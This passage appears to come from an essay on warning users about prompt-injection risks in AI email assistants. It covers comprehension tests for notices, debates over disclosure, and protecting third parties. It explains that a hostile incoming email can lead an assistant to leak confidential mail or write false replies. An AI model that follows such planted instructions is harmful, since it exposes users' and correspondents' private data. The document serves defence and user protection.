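The notice "AI can make mistakes" is true, short and sometimes useful. One developer interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* connected this idea with visible source references, which let users check whether an agent had summarised something correctly. In the email assistant, such a notice might prompt the employee to check a delivery date.

The line leads her to look for errors, so it gives her no reason to look for Harlow's prices in a reply to Northfield, since those prices may be accurate. It also suggests that any problem would be an accident, so she may not consider that the person she is answering might have caused it on purpose.

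The shorter notice also doesn't help her decide anything, because the same line appears whether the assistant has read one supplier's messages or the whole mailbox, and it offers no safer option. The longer notice identifies who could cause the harm, what they could get and which setting would make that less likely.

### Testing whether users understand the notice

The developers know what they meant, so they are poor judges of whether the notice is clear. They should test it on people who do similar work and don't know that the test is about security. There seems to be no published comprehension test for notices about prompt injection, so this procedure is a proposal.

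Each participant sets up the assistant with a dummy mailbox. The team randomly assigns people to see no notice, the short warning "AI can make mistakes", or the full notice. Everyone gets the same three settings, with none preselected or marked as recommended. Otherwise the team could not tell whether people responded to the notice or to the way the settings were presented.

The software records each person's settings before anyone asks about risk, because the questions would act as a warning. Participants then answer three questions in their own words. Two people score the answers without knowing which notice each participant saw.

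| Question | Answer that shows understanding | Answer that does not |
|---|---|---|
| What could this assistant do that would harm you or someone else? | Put private mail into a reply, or write something false because an attacker told it to | "Get a fact wrong" |
| What could cause that to happen? | An email or attachment from outside that contains instructions | "Someone steals my password", or "the AI makes something up" |
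| What could you do to avoid it? | Limit which mail the assistant can read, check replies for other people's details, or leave it off | "Choose a better password", or "don't open emails from strangers" |

The last wrong answer in the table is especially important because, if many people give it, the notice hasn't explained how the attack works. Not opening strangers' emails is familiar, sensible advice, but it doesn't help when the assistant opens them automatically.

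The team should then compare the settings each group chose. If 20% of people who saw no notice choose the limited mode, and 35% of those who saw the full notice do, the team would need about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. A small company could instead ask 10 or 20 people the questions. It would learn which phrases they misunderstand, but very little about whether the notice changes the settings people choose.

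A frightening notice could make everyone choose the limited mode, so a larger share of people choosing it does not by itself show that the notice works. The team could give half the participants a mailbox full of negotiated prices and the other half a mailbox with only routine orders. If the notice is good, the people who change their settings should mainly be those with the sensitive mailbox. Detecting that pattern would take a larger sample.

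The answers and settings are most useful together. People who explain the risk correctly but still allow a full search may have accepted the risk for good reasons, or they may have found the limited mode too inconvenient, so the team should ask why. People who choose the limited mode but cannot explain the risk are safer, but the team cannot claim they made an informed choice. If the notice changes neither the answers nor the settings, the team should rewrite it.

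The test should also include some harmful replies for participants to approve or reject. Li and colleagues found that warnings can increase trust in an agent, so even a notice that people understand could make them less careful later.

### The case for telling users

Two developers in *The Perils of Agency* saw disclosure differently. One, who works on a legal and compliance agent, said that with transparency "people can avoid the risk" or decide to take it. The other, whose team used a disclaimer about what its agent might do wrong, called this a "crappy solution" and said, "It's just giving up." The first developer assumes that people have some way to avoid the risk, while the second is describing a disclaimer that developers add because it is easy.

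The best argument for disclosure is that users know things the developer doesn't. Two employees may use the same assistant and have the same job title, but one handles public price lists while the other negotiates confidential discounts. A single setting would be needlessly strict for one or too loose for the other. If both understand the risk, each can choose a suitable setting. But this works best when the person choosing also bears most of the harm, and with email, much of the harm falls on other people.

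Disclosure could also help safer products win customers, because a buyer comparing two assistants cannot choose the safer one without knowing how they differ. If buyers asked for this information, developers would have a commercial reason to do security work they now postpone. Some of the IBM developers already prioritized risks that could put users off. One said that visible records of what the agent had relied on helped the team "not lose trust".

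There is little evidence that disclosing prompt injection risks leads buyers to choose safer products. Buyers can't easily compare products because most notices give no attack success rate and each company runs its own tests. A developer that discloses its risks may even lose customers to a competitor that discloses nothing. Disclosure is more likely to favour safer products if large customers require every supplier to report results from the same test, including attacks that adapt to each product's defences.

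### Whether disclosure shifts the burden to users

A fair objection to risk notices is that they make users responsible for managing a risk they are least able to judge. Anthropic tells users of Claude in Chrome that they "remain responsible" for everything it does on their behalf, including the messages it sends. When OpenAI launched Atlas, it told users to be cautious and monitor the agent. Willison complained that the main defence seemed to be expecting the user to watch the agent carefully at all times.

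Developers also disagree about whether to blame users when an agent fails. One participant in *The Perils of Agency* called the agent "just a tool for the office worker" and said that if it didn't work well, "the office worker is to blame". Another said that "you don't want to fire an employee" because an agent did something wrong. The second view is fairer when an attack is hard to notice. Most people in Li and colleagues' experiment missed the attack even when a warning interrupted them, so telling them to be vigilant would mostly have shifted the blame to them.

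Keeping the risk secret would not relieve users of this burden, because the employee would still suffer the harm and would have no chance to avoid it. Developers can reduce the burden by writing code that limits the damage, making the safer mode the default, and asking users only for judgments they can make. The employee can say whether her mailbox contains confidential prices, but she can't be expected to recognise every hostile email. Developers also don't have to declare her responsible for the result in the notice, which would rarely free them from liability under EU law anyway.

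The objection does apply to a notice that only advises users to be careful. In that case, the developer should add a real alternative or restrict the feature.

### Whether a notice takes the place of a repair

Writing a disclaimer takes an afternoon, while building a safeguard can take months and make the product less useful, so a team under pressure may publish a warning and consider the risk dealt with. The developer who spoke of giving up also said that "it's easy to put a disclaimer".

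The notice should be part of the security work. Each risk it describes should have an entry in the risk record, with an owner and a review date. The owner should have to explain why no available safeguard would remove the risk at an acceptable cost. If the only explanation is that the team ran out of time, the feature should stay off until the safeguard is ready. Removing a warning after a fix, as OpenAI plans to do with its labels, also gives a team a visible goal. But someone outside the team should confirm the fix, because the team could otherwise reach that goal by deleting the warning early.

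Vendors have continued to improve products after publishing warnings. Microsoft added consent for folder access within weeks of its November notice, and Anthropic strengthened its safeguards after reporting that 11.2% of attacks still got through. Both companies had other reasons to make these improvements, so disclosure may not have caused them, but the examples show that work on a risk can continue after users are told about it. No known fix removes prompt injection completely, so a team that waited for one would leave users unwarned indefinitely.

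### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Users need to know that a hostile message can cause a leak, what the leak could expose and what they can do about it. An attacker might use a detailed notice to learn what the assistant can read and which limits it has, but the general method is already public, and anyone can test it by sending an email. The notice can leave out the messages that worked, the rules of a filter and the details of a weakness that the team can still fix, because users don't need them.

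OpenAI's handling of the resignation-letter attack is a good example to follow. The company used the attack to strengthen its defences, and released a newly trained model and stronger safeguards before it published the demonstration. It described what the email made the agent do so that readers could grasp the danger, and said the demonstration would help users and researchers understand such attacks.

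Parts of the email assistant's notice help attackers a little. For example, they learn that the finance folder is out of reach and may look for invoices elsewhere in the mailbox. The employee gains more from knowing which folders the limit covers, because she can move sensitive mail into them. If publishing a limit would make it useless, the limit was probably too weak to rely on.

### People who never see the notice

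An employee at another company may expose Harlow's prices by accepting the risk of using an assistant that Harlow has never heard of. Even if her choice is informed, she can't make it on Harlow's behalf. Anthropic acknowledges this problem by warning that Claude can see other people's private information, but it leaves the user to protect those people.

Developers can reach some of these people by adding a line to each reply:

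> An AI assistant helped write this email and can read messages you send us. A stranger could trick it into revealing your messages. You can use this link to keep them away from it.

The link should add the customer's address to a list that code checks before the assistant reads or searches any mail. A request in an email would be less reliable because the assistant might misread it. The block should also cover older messages and copies quoted in other people's emails, which will be harder to find.

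Even this line reaches only people who receive a reply. Someone who wrote to the company years ago will never see it, though their bank details may still be in the mailbox. The company could publish the same information on its website, but few former customers would look for it there. The developers therefore have to protect these people by limiting what the assistant can read and send, and should set those limits as if these people have not agreed to any of the risk.
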